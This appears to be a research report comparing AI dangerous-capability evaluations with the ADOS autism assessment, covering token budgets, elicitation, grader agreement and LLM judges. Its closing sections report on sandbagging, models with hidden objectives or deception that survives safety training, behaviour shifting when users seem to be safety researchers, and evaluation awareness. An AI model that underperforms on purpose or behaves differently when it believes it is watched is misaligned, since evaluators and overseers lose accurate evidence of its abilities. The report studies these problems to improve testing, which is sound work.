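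Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found much smaller effects on success. Changing the agent software moved a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest of these gaps was clearly distinguishable from zero. However, tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. That would matter a lot in a test with a tight token limit, because software that used more tokens would run out first. A battery that fixed the token budget but let developers choose the software would not really give every model the same chance.

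A fixed scaffold doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, since it may suit one model better than another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely different scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models, with higher values meaning closer agreement. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, although the second figure is very uncertain and could be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.577. A scaffold can also change which tasks a model solves without changing its overall score. The paper recommends testing every model under several scaffolds if the aim is to learn about the model itself. This seems right for a fixed battery too, which could easily specify three scaffolds instead of one.

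### How far the budget moves scores

The evidence on budgets comes mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual on hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the larger budgets than older ones did.

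Success rates in AISI's tests rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 points. If a battery had a cut-off at 20%, this model would reach it at about 14 million tokens. It would score below the cut-off with a budget of 10 million and above it with 20 million, so whoever set the budget would decide the result, probably without meaning to.

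AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the work to software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. On its hacking tasks, the best models' 80% time horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The longest task in the suite took 12 hours in an earlier AISI analysis, so the 14-hour figure may be partly extrapolated. A simulated network attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours provides more direct evidence. No model AISI tested completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

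More tokens don't help on every test. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. If so, a tight budget would distort a cybersecurity score more than a score for written biology advice. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds diminishing returns and an eventual plateau among the models of every release period it studied. This doesn't necessarily conflict with AISI's finding of equal gains per doubling, since such gains already mean that each extra token adds less than the last, and the plateau may come later for newer models.

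*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that results may plateau either because more computing doesn't help or because the protocol prevented the model from using it. AISI's agents, for instance, needed a tool that condensed their earlier work so they could keep track of it over 50 million tokens. Without a similar tool, a large token budget might have made little difference.

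### Typical and maximum performance

The psychologist Lee Cronbach distinguished tests of maximum performance, such as an arithmetic exam, from tests of typical performance, such as a questionnaire about habits. The first kind measures the best a person can do, and the second measures what the person usually does. The ADOS samples typical behaviour, or at least behaviour with an unfamiliar adult for 45 minutes, so coaching would spoil the result. An examiner who got a child to make eye contact by asking five times would learn that the child can do it, but not whether the child usually does.

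A dangerous-capability test measures what a determined user could get out of the model. Such a user will reword a refused request, try again after a failure, and look for better tools, so an evaluator who does these things is imitating the threat. But if the evaluator's prompt contains the hard part of the solution, the score partly reflects the evaluator's own knowledge. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a related mistake, in which evaluators overestimate the model because they tune their methods on the same tasks they use for the final score. AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

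The maximum also depends on who is trying to elicit it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching the effort to what the relevant attackers could realistically manage, with some allowance for techniques discovered after release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which ties the resources for elicitation to those of the actors in its threat models. The paper scores this provision at 75% and calls for the developer to add what it assumes those resources to be and how much computing it would use for extra training. Without such figures, two evaluators could follow the same policy while one spends a day on elicitation and the other spends a month.

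A fixed protocol makes results comparable, but it can badly understate this maximum. The choice of token budget can also change how fast models appear to improve, even when every model in a series gets the same budget. AISI tracks progress in hacking with a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and on that basis estimated that time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, AISI later found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens.

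### Reporting two scores

Evaluators could report two scores for each model, one under a fixed protocol and one after open-ended elicitation with a stated budget. AISI comes close to this, with one series at 2.5 million tokens and other runs at much larger token budgets. The two figures for Claude Opus 4.5, 45.9% and 55.4%, show what such a report might look like, although the higher one comes from an ordinary commercial product and is unlikely to be the model's limit.

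The settings could be divided like this:

| Setting | Fixed protocol | Open-ended elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Published wordings, the same for every model | Any wording that does not supply the answer |
| Tools and agent software | A few published packages | Anything the evaluators can find or build |
| Tokens and attempts | The same for every model | Up to a stated maximum |
| Refusals | Reported separately from failures | Evaluators try to get past them |
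| Model version | Low-refusal version | Low-refusal version, with extra training allowed |

Both columns use a low-refusal version because both scores concern ability. The product with its safeguards would need a separate test.

The fixed score leaves evaluators little discretion once testing begins. They still have to decide whether a crashed run should count and whether an evasive answer is a refusal, but they could publish rules for this and keep the logs. Much of the necessary software already exists. AISI maintains Inspect, an open-source toolkit that includes more than 200 ready-made evaluations and records each run in detail. METR has built its own testing platform on it. Most of the discretion would move to the people who design the protocol, who would choose the scaffolds and the token limit as well as the tasks.

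The open-ended score leaves evaluators much more discretion. A stated budget limits how much time and compute they use, but doesn't show how well they use it. A developer could use 500 hours and a billion tokens on approaches it had little reason to expect to work, then truthfully report both numbers. Even evaluators who want a high score may not get the highest one the model can reach. In *Early lessons*, AISI said it had a long way to go before it could claim to get close to the best that a well-motivated actor could achieve.

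The fixed score gives outsiders a way to check the open-ended one. Suppose an old model scored 40% under the protocol and 60% after open-ended elicitation, and its successor scores 55% and 61%. The successor is stronger under identical conditions, yet its score after elicitation is almost the same. There may be an innocent explanation, such as tasks that no model can do, but an auditor would have a specific reason to ask whether the evaluators tried as hard the second time, and could give another team the same budget to find out. An auditor who saw only the elicited scores, 60% and 61%, would have no such reason.

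Some evaluators would still object to the fixed score. AISI argues that fixed-budget tests can systematically underestimate models, especially the newest, because they cut off the longest and hardest tasks first. AISI and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* both recommend reporting a curve that shows how performance rises with the budget. A single low score could also mislead people if it is quoted without the higher one. Given these objections, the fixed score should never be the only evidence that a model is safe.

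Evaluators can still use a fixed protocol, because it can specify a large budget and include the whole curve of success against budget. An evaluator who lets every attempt run to 50 million tokens, and records when each success occurs, can read off the results for most smaller budgets from the same runs. AISI's runs with that limit cost about $10 on average. One of AISI's analyses used 78 hacking tasks, and ten attempts at each would cost about $7,800 at that price, which is trivial for a frontier developer. AISI is also working on "minimum informative budgets", which would let evaluators stop when more computing no longer lets the model solve harder tasks. Such a rule would take one of the more consequential choices away from the people running the test.

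A curve over tokens can't replace the open-ended score, because it captures only one kind of effort and doesn't show what a better scaffold or extra training would add. In biology, specialists' time is often the scarce resource, so a stated budget would have to give their hours and qualifications as well as the tokens. An expert's 16 hours with a model are harder to standardise than 50 million tokens, since another expert might ask better questions.

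## Scoring what was observed

An ADOS examiner has to turn notes on up to an hour of play and conversation into a numerical score. An evaluator of an AI model similarly has to score a long answer about virology or the log of an attempted break-in. Two people can score the same material differently, so researchers in both fields have measured how much a score depends on who gives it.

### From codes to a total

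Modules 1 to 4 of the ADOS each have 29 to 34 items. Only 14 of these count toward the total score in the first three modules, and 15 in the revised version of Module 4 (Zander, Willfors and colleagues, 2015, *The objectivity of the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS)*).

Chojnicka and Pisula (2017), in *Adaptation and Validation of the ADOS-2, Polish Version*, explain how codes are converted to scores. Codes of 0, 1 and 2 stay the same, a 3 becomes a 2, and the special codes 7, 8 and 9 become 0, so a total over 14 items can't exceed 28. Converting 3 to 2 removes some disagreement, because two examiners who hesitate between those codes end up with the same score. Converting the special codes to 0 can add disagreement. If one examiner gives a 2 and another decides that the behaviour doesn't fit the scale, their scores for that item differ by two points, and the second examiner's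 code counts as no abnormality. An evaluator who counts a model's crashed run as a failure makes a similar choice.

### The research standard

Researchers must show that they can score the ADOS before they collect data with it. The UCSF STAR Center requires them to reach at least 80% agreement with one of its staff or an independent trainer on six administrations spread across the modules. They must reach 80% separately on the items in the algorithm and on the whole protocol.

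Calculating agreement separately for the algorithm items matters because those items determine the total. A trainee who disagrees with the trainer on 5 of 29 items has 83% agreement, which passes. But if all five are among the 14 algorithm items, agreement on those is only 64%, and the trainee could get a very different total.

Passing once isn't enough, since even skilled clinicians "drift" in their scoring. The Center recommends that a second reliable coder independently score about one in every five to ten administrations. A researcher who established reliability only with a colleague, rather than with the Center or an independent trainer, may not train others in the lab. Otherwise, trainees could pass on a small misreading of a code until everyone in the lab agreed on it.

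### Agreement in research and in clinics

In *The autism diagnostic observation schedule-generic*, Lord and colleagues reported substantial agreement between raters on individual items and excellent agreement on the totals for each area of behaviour. Zander and colleagues summarise the developers' figures. Twelve raters scored 98 people, with 20 to 29 for each module. The median weighted kappa for items was .78 in Module 1 and between .60 and .65 in the other modules. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so it falls less when two raters give a 1 and a 2 than when they give a 0 and a 2. For the combined social and communication total, the intraclass correlation was .92, meaning that nearly all the variation in scores came from differences between the people assessed.

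Those raters worked under very good conditions. All twelve had met the research standard, and they compared their coding in weekly meetings during the study.

Zander and colleagues wanted to know how well ordinary clinicians agree without special preparation. They took 40 recordings of routine assessments, ten for each of Modules 1 to 4, and had five raters score each one. The 15 raters worked at 13 clinical centres in Sweden and, to keep preparation minimal, met only twice before the study. Three were certified trainers, but the basic course there lasts two and a half days and includes no formal check on scoring. For each recording, four raters did not know the diagnosis, and the fifth was the clinician who had examined the person.

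| | Module 1 | Module 2 | Module 3 | Module 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reliability of items | .83 | .74 | .74 | .75 |
| Reliability of the overall total | .92 | .89 | .85 | .90 |
| Agreement on classification | 82% | 64% | 74% | 78% |
| Fleiss' kappa for classification | .39 | .22 | .19 | .55 |
| Developers' raters: agreement on classification | 93% | 87% | 81% | 84% |

Classification here means only whether the total score reached the autism spectrum cut-off, the lower of the two. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters.

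Zander and colleagues are probably too generous when they conclude, in line with the first two rows, that the clinicians' reliability on items and totals was basically in the same range as the researchers'. They describe their coefficient as a modified ICC(1,k), and coefficients of that type estimate the reliability of the average of several raters, in this case five, whereas a patient usually has only one. Under the standard Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of .90 for the average of five raters corresponds to roughly .64 for one rater, and .75 corresponds to roughly .38.

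Two clinicians gave the median item exactly the same code about 60 to 65% of the time, well below the developers' figures for most items. For the conversation item in Module 3, the clinicians agreed 40% of the time and the developers' raters 87%. Agreement on unusual eye contact was higher, between 76% and 82% in every module. The reliability of the anxiety item in Module 1, which doesn't count towards the total, was only .23.

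### Agreement beyond chance

In Module 3, agreement of 74% went with a kappa of only .19. The formula for kappa explains how this can happen:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters each flag 90 of 100 recordings and clear the other 10. They both flag 85 but clear only 5 of the same recordings, so they agree on 90%. If each had flagged 90% at random, they would both have flagged 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both cleared 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, giving a chance agreement of 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, so the raters achieved less than half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

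If the same raters had each flagged half the recordings and still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. So kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as on the raters. The Module 3 figures imply a chance agreement of about 68%, as happens when raters put around four in five people above the cut-off. With only ten recordings per module, one or two difficult cases could change these kappas substantially.

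### Training, meetings and borderline cases

The clinicians had less training than the developers' raters and hardly any meetings, but they also rated harder cases. Of the 40 people, nine had the neighbouring diagnosis then in use and eight had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Raters classified 10 of the 13 people with autistic disorder consistently, but only 2 of the 9 with the neighbouring diagnosis and 2 of the 8 with ADHD. People in these last two groups often score near the cut-off, where one point can change the category.

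Without those two groups, the clinicians' agreement rose from 74.5% to 86%. But the developers' raters also did better when the neighbouring diagnosis was left out, reaching 90 to 100%. The clinicians were behind by very roughly ten points on either mix of cases, so difficult cases probably don't explain the whole gap. Zander and colleagues also cite a study of Module 4 in which five research-reliable psychologists, who met regularly to calibrate their ratings, scored 93 adults. Agreement was 89% and kappa .73, even though some of the adults had schizophrenia or psychopathy, which should make the task harder. None of these studies separates the effect of the initial training from that of the meetings. A battery for AI models that copied the written codes but left out the training and meetings would probably get agreement closer to the clinicians'.

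### Three ways to score a model

Automatic checks are the cheapest method. A program compares the model's answer with a key, runs the code it wrote, or looks for a secret string that the model could only have found by breaking into the target system. No raters are involved, so the same output always gets the same mark. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, explain that multiple-choice questions are easy to score automatically but that open answers give a much more complete picture of what a model can do. But programs handle open answers badly. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) warn in the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* that text-matching methods can miss the meaning of an answer or fail because of its phrasing or format.

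Experts can score open answers, but they are slow and don't always agree. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of economically valuable work, professionals compared work from their own occupation without knowing who or what had produced it. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and two experts agreed 71% of the time. *PRBench* (2025), which tests professional reasoning, gave experts a list of criteria to mark as present or absent. Agreement between two experts, corrected for chance, was still only .589 (kappa).

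The third method is to give the rubric to a model judge. On *PRBench*, two of the three model judges tested agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, with kappas of .603 and .605. The other judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed with the experts less, with a kappa of .535. The automated grader for *GDPval* agreed with experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. A review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), found 13 studies that reported agreement rates between model judges and experts, ranging from 66% to 96% with a median of 83%.

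Agreement is much higher when the criteria are factual. The rubrics in *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of long professional tasks, cover computed values, required fields and formatting. Human raters agreed with each other on 99.8% of verdicts, and the model judge agreed with them on 96.2%. Chance agreement was 57.6%, which gives the judge a kappa of about .91. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a programming benchmark that also splits its rubrics into small, self-contained items, two pairings of frontier-model judges had kappas of .746 and .837. One judge scored the same answers five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of items.

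The evidence closest to a dangerous-capability test comes from the RAND report, which includes two biology benchmarks too sensitive to publish. On one, three biologists with doctorates scored 48 open answers about designing and creating bacteria that secrete superantigens, a class of toxin. Using the same rubric, GPT-4.1 gave scores that differed from theirs by 12% of the scale on average. Scores from three research assistants with at most introductory college biology differed by 19%, but the gap between GPT-4.1 and the assistants was not statistically significant once Dev and colleagues controlled for individual graders. On the other benchmark, which covered agents trying to order DNA, GPT-4.1 was off by only 4%, but a single expert had graded each log, so it is unknown how closely a second expert would have agreed. The models used as judges in the report are old by now, and current ones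 may well do better.

A model judge can agree closely with human graders on one kind of text but not on another. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, tested whether a model judge could replace a human reviewer. Measured against a single expert's grades, GPT-5.4-mini passed the test when grading solutions written by people but failed it when grading solutions written by models. The failure is more relevant to a capability battery, where a judge reads almost nothing but text written by models.

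### Lenient and severe judges

Two judges can agree on which model is best and still give it very different marks. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking came first whichever judge did the scoring, but Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave marks 1.5 to 2 times as high as Claude Sonnet 4's. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) had three frontier judges score the work of 32 models. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of .99, but their absolute agreement on individual answers was only .67, and it was lowest for the best answers. Such differences matter more for a battery with cut-offs, which depends on the marks themselves, than for a leaderboard, which needs only the order. Low agreement on the best answers is a particular problem because the battery's hardest decisions concern the strongest models.

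In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured severity directly by giving 12 model judges the same student essays. On a Portuguese-language exam marked out of 1,000, the most severe and the most lenient judge differed by 219 points. All 12 judges' scores correlated similarly with the human marks (.47 to .56), so anyone who checked only the correlations would have missed the difference. On a set of English essays, the most severe and most lenient judges differed by 15 to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

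Severity also changed with each of the five new model versions that Sunkavalli tested, by up to 133 points. On a test scored from 0 to 1, a shift of that size could take a model from 0.85 to about 0.72 with no change in its answers. Averaging repeated marks from the same judge makes them more stable but doesn't remove the bias, whereas calibration reduces it. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 essays with known human marks were enough to remove most of the error that calibration can remove. In the worst case, calibration cut the share of wrongful fails at a pass mark from 56% to 10%. These were student essays and the human marks came from online practice platforms, so the figures may not carry over to virology or hacking.

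### Discretion in the rubric and the checker

An automatic check removes variation between raters, but someone has to write it. Suppose a hacking task has ten steps and a secret string at the end. A model that completes nine steps scores 0 if the checker looks only for the string, and 0.9 if it gives credit for each step. Neither checker is wrong, but the choice between them changes the score by more than two careful graders would usually differ. Anthropic's DNA test had a similar problem, since its automatic marking could reject designs that might work.

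Raters can also disagree when a rubric does not specify how to mark an answer. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, 2026) compared three human examiners and 26 model judges on 15 cases from Thai bar-exam essays. All 29 raters gave similar marks on the ten cases where the rubric was explicit. For the other five, the rubric did not specify how to mark a correct final answer that left out the decisive legal citation. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points, and the third gave 1 or 2.

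None of the 26 models marked the way the third examiner did, so agreement across all 15 cases was much higher among three leading models than among the human examiners (.77 against .36 on a coefficient similar to kappa). This agreement did not show whether the citation should matter, because the models had all followed one reading of an unclear rule. A developer who looked only at their agreement would not have known that a second reading existed. The same problem might arise in a biology test if a protocol is right except for one missing step, which one expert considers trivial and another considers the hardest part.

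A rubric's structure alone can make judges agree. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* found that giving judges the same rubric structure was enough to restore 62% of their total agreement. It argues that judges often rely on shared surface features instead of the quality of the work, and recommends putting expert knowledge into the rubric. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), the correlation between a model judge's grades and experts' grades was .204 without the experts' rubric and .627 with it. Someone with no financial expertise wrote the prompt used without the rubric, so part of the gain may be due to a weak initial prompt.

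Adding detail to a rubric doesn't always make scoring more accurate. In the RAND report, GPT-4.1 scored responses to harmful requests with an average error of about 10% of the scale using the original rubric, and about 44% using a version that a model had rewritten to be clearer and more structured. A developer who can revise the rubric after seeing the results therefore has a lot of influence over them, even if a machine does all the marking.

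A battery's developers could limit this by publishing the rubric's general rules in advance and logging every change. An outside body could hold any details that are too dangerous to publish. Evaluators would also have to rescore earlier models' answers with any revised rubric, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a higher score came from a stronger model or a more lenient rubric.

### Certifying graders

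The people and models that grade dangerous-capability tests have no equivalent of the ADOS research standard. Creating one would require a reference set of answers with agreed scores. Every grader would have to score this set before grading a real test. To build it, several experts would score each answer independently and then discuss their differences. If they still disagreed because the rubric didn't cover the case, a rule would have to be added to the rubric before the answer could go into the set. At an hour per answer, three experts would need 600 hours in total to score a set of 200, before any discussion. That is a lot of expert time, but the same set would serve many evaluations.

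Given the result from *BenGER*, the answers in the set should come mostly from recent models, and they should include plenty of difficult cases. An ADOS-style pass mark of 80% agreement would not be enough, because if 5% of the answers are dangerous, a grader who calls everything safe agrees with the reference 95% of the time. There should be a separate requirement for dangerous answers, and the set needs enough of them to test it. A grader would have to catch 29 out of 29 dangerous answers to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten. Average severity also needs its own limit.

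The reference scores need a stated definition of agreement, because without one a developer could truthfully advertise whichever figure is higher. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* describes an LLM judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

Human and model graders could take the same basic test, but model judges need some extra checks. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) provides software that builds such checks automatically. The software edits an answer without changing its meaning to see whether the score stays the same, then alters the meaning to see whether the score changes. A judge may also favour its own answers, which is a concern when a developer uses its own model as the judge. The other RAND report lists this bias among the known weaknesses of model judges. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock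 and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical method from AISI that can assess the graders while it estimates the main result, so evaluators wouldn't need a separate study for every bias.

A certificate for a model judge should apply to one version with one prompt. Sunkavalli lost access to one judge mid-study when its provider retired it, so a battery that depends on a single commercial model may suddenly have no certified grader. Evaluators could keep an open-weight model in reserve. They could also rescore a fixed sample on a schedule, much as ADOS researchers double-score some sessions. Rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100.

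The ADOS rule on who may train others would be useful here too. Each judge should have to qualify against the experts' scores. Certifying a new judge by comparing it with the old one takes almost no effort, but any error in the old judge would pass to the new one.

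## Where scoring social interaction fails to carry over to text

Graders can agree perfectly on a score that measures the wrong thing. ADOS codes describe how a person behaves with someone else in the room, but evaluators of language models usually have only text. Some of that behavior does not exist in text, and the rest may have different causes in a model. These differences matter a lot when evaluators want to know whether a model would deceive its users, but hardly at all when the task is to break into a server, because the attempt either works or fails.

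### What a transcript loses

Many ADOS items need a body or shared timing, such as those covering eye contact, gestures, facial expressions directed at the examiner and, for the youngest children, whether the child responds when the examiner calls their name. A written transcript of a child's session would lose nearly all of this. A text-only model has no gaze or face to record. It also can't fail to respond to its name, because the software runs it whenever a message arrives and it returns some text each time. A slow reply may only mean that the server was busy. A model can add a smiley face or write that it is nodding, but an evaluator who coded these as facial expression or gesture would be scoring writing style.

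The ADOS items on conversation, reporting events and asking for information carry over to text better, since they consist largely of words. A reader of the transcript can still judge whether a reply follows from the last remark and gives the other person something to respond to, but can't hear the tone of voice or see the glances and hesitations that help two people take turns. These items also assume that both people choose when to speak and have lives to talk about. A chatbot usually replies only when someone writes to it, and any weekend it describes is fictional. An agent can report the work it has just done, and evaluators can compare its summary with the log. That comparison checks whether the summary is true, while the ADOS item concerns how well the person describes an event to a listener.

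Overall ratings, such as the quality of rapport, are the hardest to carry over. The examiner bases them partly on how comfortable the session felt and how much effort it took to keep going, which someone reading the transcript later did not experience. An evaluator who chats with a model does experience the conversation, but developers train chatbots on what people like, so a comfortable conversation may show little except that the training worked.

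The conversational items also seem less useful for diagnosis, at least in fluent children. *Parent-reported and clinician-observed autism spectrum disorder (ASD) symptoms in children* (Grzadzinski, Dick and colleagues, 2016) compared 164 autistic children with 48 children who had ADHD but not autism. Autism clinics had assessed all of them. The table gives the share of each group with a code above 0.

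| Item | Autistic | ADHD, not autistic |
|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions directed to examiner | 67% | 13% |
| Unusual eye contact | 71% | 31% |
| Quality of social overtures | 70% | 27% |
| Amount of reciprocal social communication | 68% | 25% |
| Conversation | 80% | 50% |
| Offers information | 41% | 13% |
| Asks for information | 86% | 77% |
| Stereotyped or idiosyncratic words or phrases | 71% | 31% |

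Grzadzinski and colleagues counted a social item as an adequate discriminator if more than 66% of the autistic children and fewer than 33% of the others had a code above 0. Only the items in the top four rows passed. Two of them depend on seeing the child's face, and the other two are broad judgements about the interaction. The clinicians had seen the ADOS results when they made their diagnoses, which may have exaggerated the differences. Unusual wording, however, separated the groups about as well as eye contact did, and a transcript preserves most of it, though the researchers did not apply their standard to that item. So a text version of the ADOS would keep something useful but lose most of what makes the test work.

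### What happened when clinicians changed the medium

Clinicians have already had to adapt the ADOS to much smaller changes than a move to text. During the COVID-19 pandemic, masks hid people's faces. Over video, eye contact was arguably impossible to judge, and young children's parents would have had to run the tasks themselves. Dow, Holbrook and colleagues (2021) argued in *The Brief Observation of Symptoms of Autism (BOSA)* that clinicians should not apply standard ADOS-2 scoring to such sessions. They tested the BOSA as an alternative. It is a 12- to 14-minute interaction with a parent or clinician using standard toys, games or question cards, and a clinician trained in the ADOS-2 scores it live or from a recording.

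Researchers rebuilt the scoring from the individual codes, using 453 sessions with 307 people. They dropped items that coders had been unable to score at least half the time, reduced the remaining codes to present or absent, and derived a new cut-off for each module. No module's total includes asking for information or reporting events, two of the items that would carry over best to text.

Raters scoring the BOSA agreed closely, with reliability from .90 to .95, but a BOSA total could not simply stand in for an ADOS-2 total. The two totals correlated at .74 for the Toddler Module and .63 for Module 3, and a correlation of .63 means they share only about 40% of their variance. Some of the mismatch may be due to people behaving differently on different days, although ten people who took the BOSA twice within a week got very similar scores (.95). The evidence for remote use is also more limited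 than the sample size suggests, because only 20 of the caregiver-led sessions took place over video.

Phillips, Wright and colleagues (2021) adapted the test for deaf children in *Adapting and validating the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule Version 2*. A panel of 35 experts reviewed every activity and code over three rounds. Calling a child's name from behind made no sense for many deaf children, so the panel replaced it with another way of getting the child's attention. The panel also replaced the toothbrushing task, because in many sign languages a request to show how you brush your teeth already contains the gestures the examiner is looking for. Coders had to learn that some facial expressions are part of the grammar of sign languages, and to count only those that convey a feeling or thought.

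Unlike the BOSA team, Phillips and colleagues kept the published cut-offs. Among 122 deaf children, the adapted test flagged 73% of those with autism and cleared 71% of those without. The researchers had aimed for 85% and 60%, so the test missed more autistic children than they had hoped, even though experts had reviewed every task and code. Two clinicians also scored the same recordings, and their agreement on comparison scores (kappa) was .467 across Modules 1 to 3. It was .828 in Module 1 and .457 in Module 3, the module for fluent children. The type of kappa used normally gives no credit for near misses, so some of the disagreements may have been small.

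Both teams could check their versions against people with known diagnoses. Checking a social test for models the same way would require models whose tendencies evaluators already know. The nearest substitute is a model organism, a model that researchers have trained to have some property so that they can study it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites examples with hidden objectives and with deceptive behaviour that persisted through safety training. A test is inadequate if it misses a tendency that researchers trained into a model, but even a test that finds it might miss the same tendency when it arises in ordinary training, where it could look quite different.

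### The same score from different causes

Even face to face, a high ADOS total can have several causes. In a study by Grzadzinski and colleagues, 21% of the 48 children with ADHD reached the autism spectrum cut-off. The families of these 48 children had sought an autism assessment, so the share among all children with ADHD is probably lower. *Module-specific diagnostic accuracy of ADOS-2 in real-world clinical referral populations*, a meta-analysis, reports a pooled specificity of 0.74, with lower values in psychiatric settings and among adults.

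Trevisan, Foss-Feig and colleagues (2020), in *Autism Spectrum Disorder and Schizophrenia Are Better Differentiated by Positive Symptoms*, examined why some adults with schizophrenia score in the autism range on the ADOS-2. Of 39 adults with schizophrenia but not autism, 17 scored above the lower cut-off, compared with none of the 40 adults without a psychiatric diagnosis. The researchers divided the items into those that record missing typical behaviour, such as few gestures, and those that record atypical behaviour, such as echoing someone's words. Adults with schizophrenia and autistic adults overlapped on the first set of items, and the second set separated them better.

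When a model doesn't show a capability in a test, the reason is ambiguous too. As with WMDP, a poor answer about growing a pathogen may come from ignorance or from refusal, and testing a low-refusal version makes refusal a less likely explanation. The model may also be underperforming deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, and that is harder to rule out. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but there was not yet evidence that they did so spontaneously. The AISI report dates from December 2025, so it doesn't cover the models that companies are now testing.

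In the same month, AISI published the results of an auditing game that tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In an auditing game, investigators look for a concealed property in a model. Evaluators can also look for models that solve hard tasks and fail easier ones, although ordinary unevenness in ability can produce the same pattern. A low score might reflect sandbagging, but a success is much easier to interpret because a model can't fake a working exploit.

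### The examiner's influence

ADOS examiners take part in the interaction they score, so they affect the behavior they observe. BOSA data give an idea of how much this matters. Among 46 people who did one session with a caregiver and one with a clinician, the two scores matched exactly for only 23%, were within one point for 47%, and were within three points for 86%. The recommended cut-offs range from 3 to 9, so a three-point difference can easily change a result. Dow and colleagues point out that some parents are used to giving their child a lot of support, whereas an ADOS examiner deliberately holds back at first to see what the child does alone.

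In many tests of models, the other party is a simulated user with an invented name. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study of what they call user awareness, in which a model infers from clues who it is talking to. They gave Claude models 280 user identities through Claude Code, mostly by adding an email address and a short note on the person's background. The identities came in four groups of 70:

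- well-known people in AI, with an emphasis on safety researchers
- people with ordinary names at the same organisations
- celebrities from outside AI
- invented members of the general US population

The tasks were unrelated to the user. The model had to predict what it would do in an ethical dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard question, grade another answer, or respond to a borderline request. Each task had about 100 items, which were the same for every identity.

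The average effects were small. Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted with well-known people in AI than with ordinary users. Its estimated chance of solving a hard question was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It refused borderline requests outright at about the same rate. People with ordinary names at the same organisations produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so both the employer and the name seem to matter.

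A few individuals had much larger effects. For one prominent researcher, the model's confidence in its own predictions fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the range for ordinary users. Zhong and colleagues then tested that person's identity on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22 of them, significantly in 16, and rose significantly in none. The shifts were not consistently larger or smaller in newer models. When the team ran all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, a model from another developer, eight of the ten with the largest effects were again safety researchers. But the person with the largest effect on Claude ranked only 45th, so evaluators can't use one list of influential names for every model.

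These results concern models' self-reports and grading, not their performance on tasks. A model that gives itself a lower chance of solving a problem may still solve it just as often. In pilot runs, the researchers found no such effect on several tasks with more objective answers, such as judging whether a transcript showed a model gaming its reward. Three of four detailed grading rubrics also closed the gap in grades, although the longest did not.

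A battery that measures behaviour should therefore treat the simulated user as one of its settings, along with the prompt and the tools. It would be better to run the same items with several kinds of user and report the spread of results than to use one simulated user for every model. A single user would make the results comparable but might miss behaviour that appears only with certain people. Varying the user is much easier than varying the examiner in the ADOS, since nobody can give a child the same session with 280 different examiners.

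### Recognising a test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can do this when asked. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, then asked 12 models up to five questions about each, such as whether the exchange seemed meant for a practical purpose or for assessment.

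They scored the answers with AUROC, here the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones.

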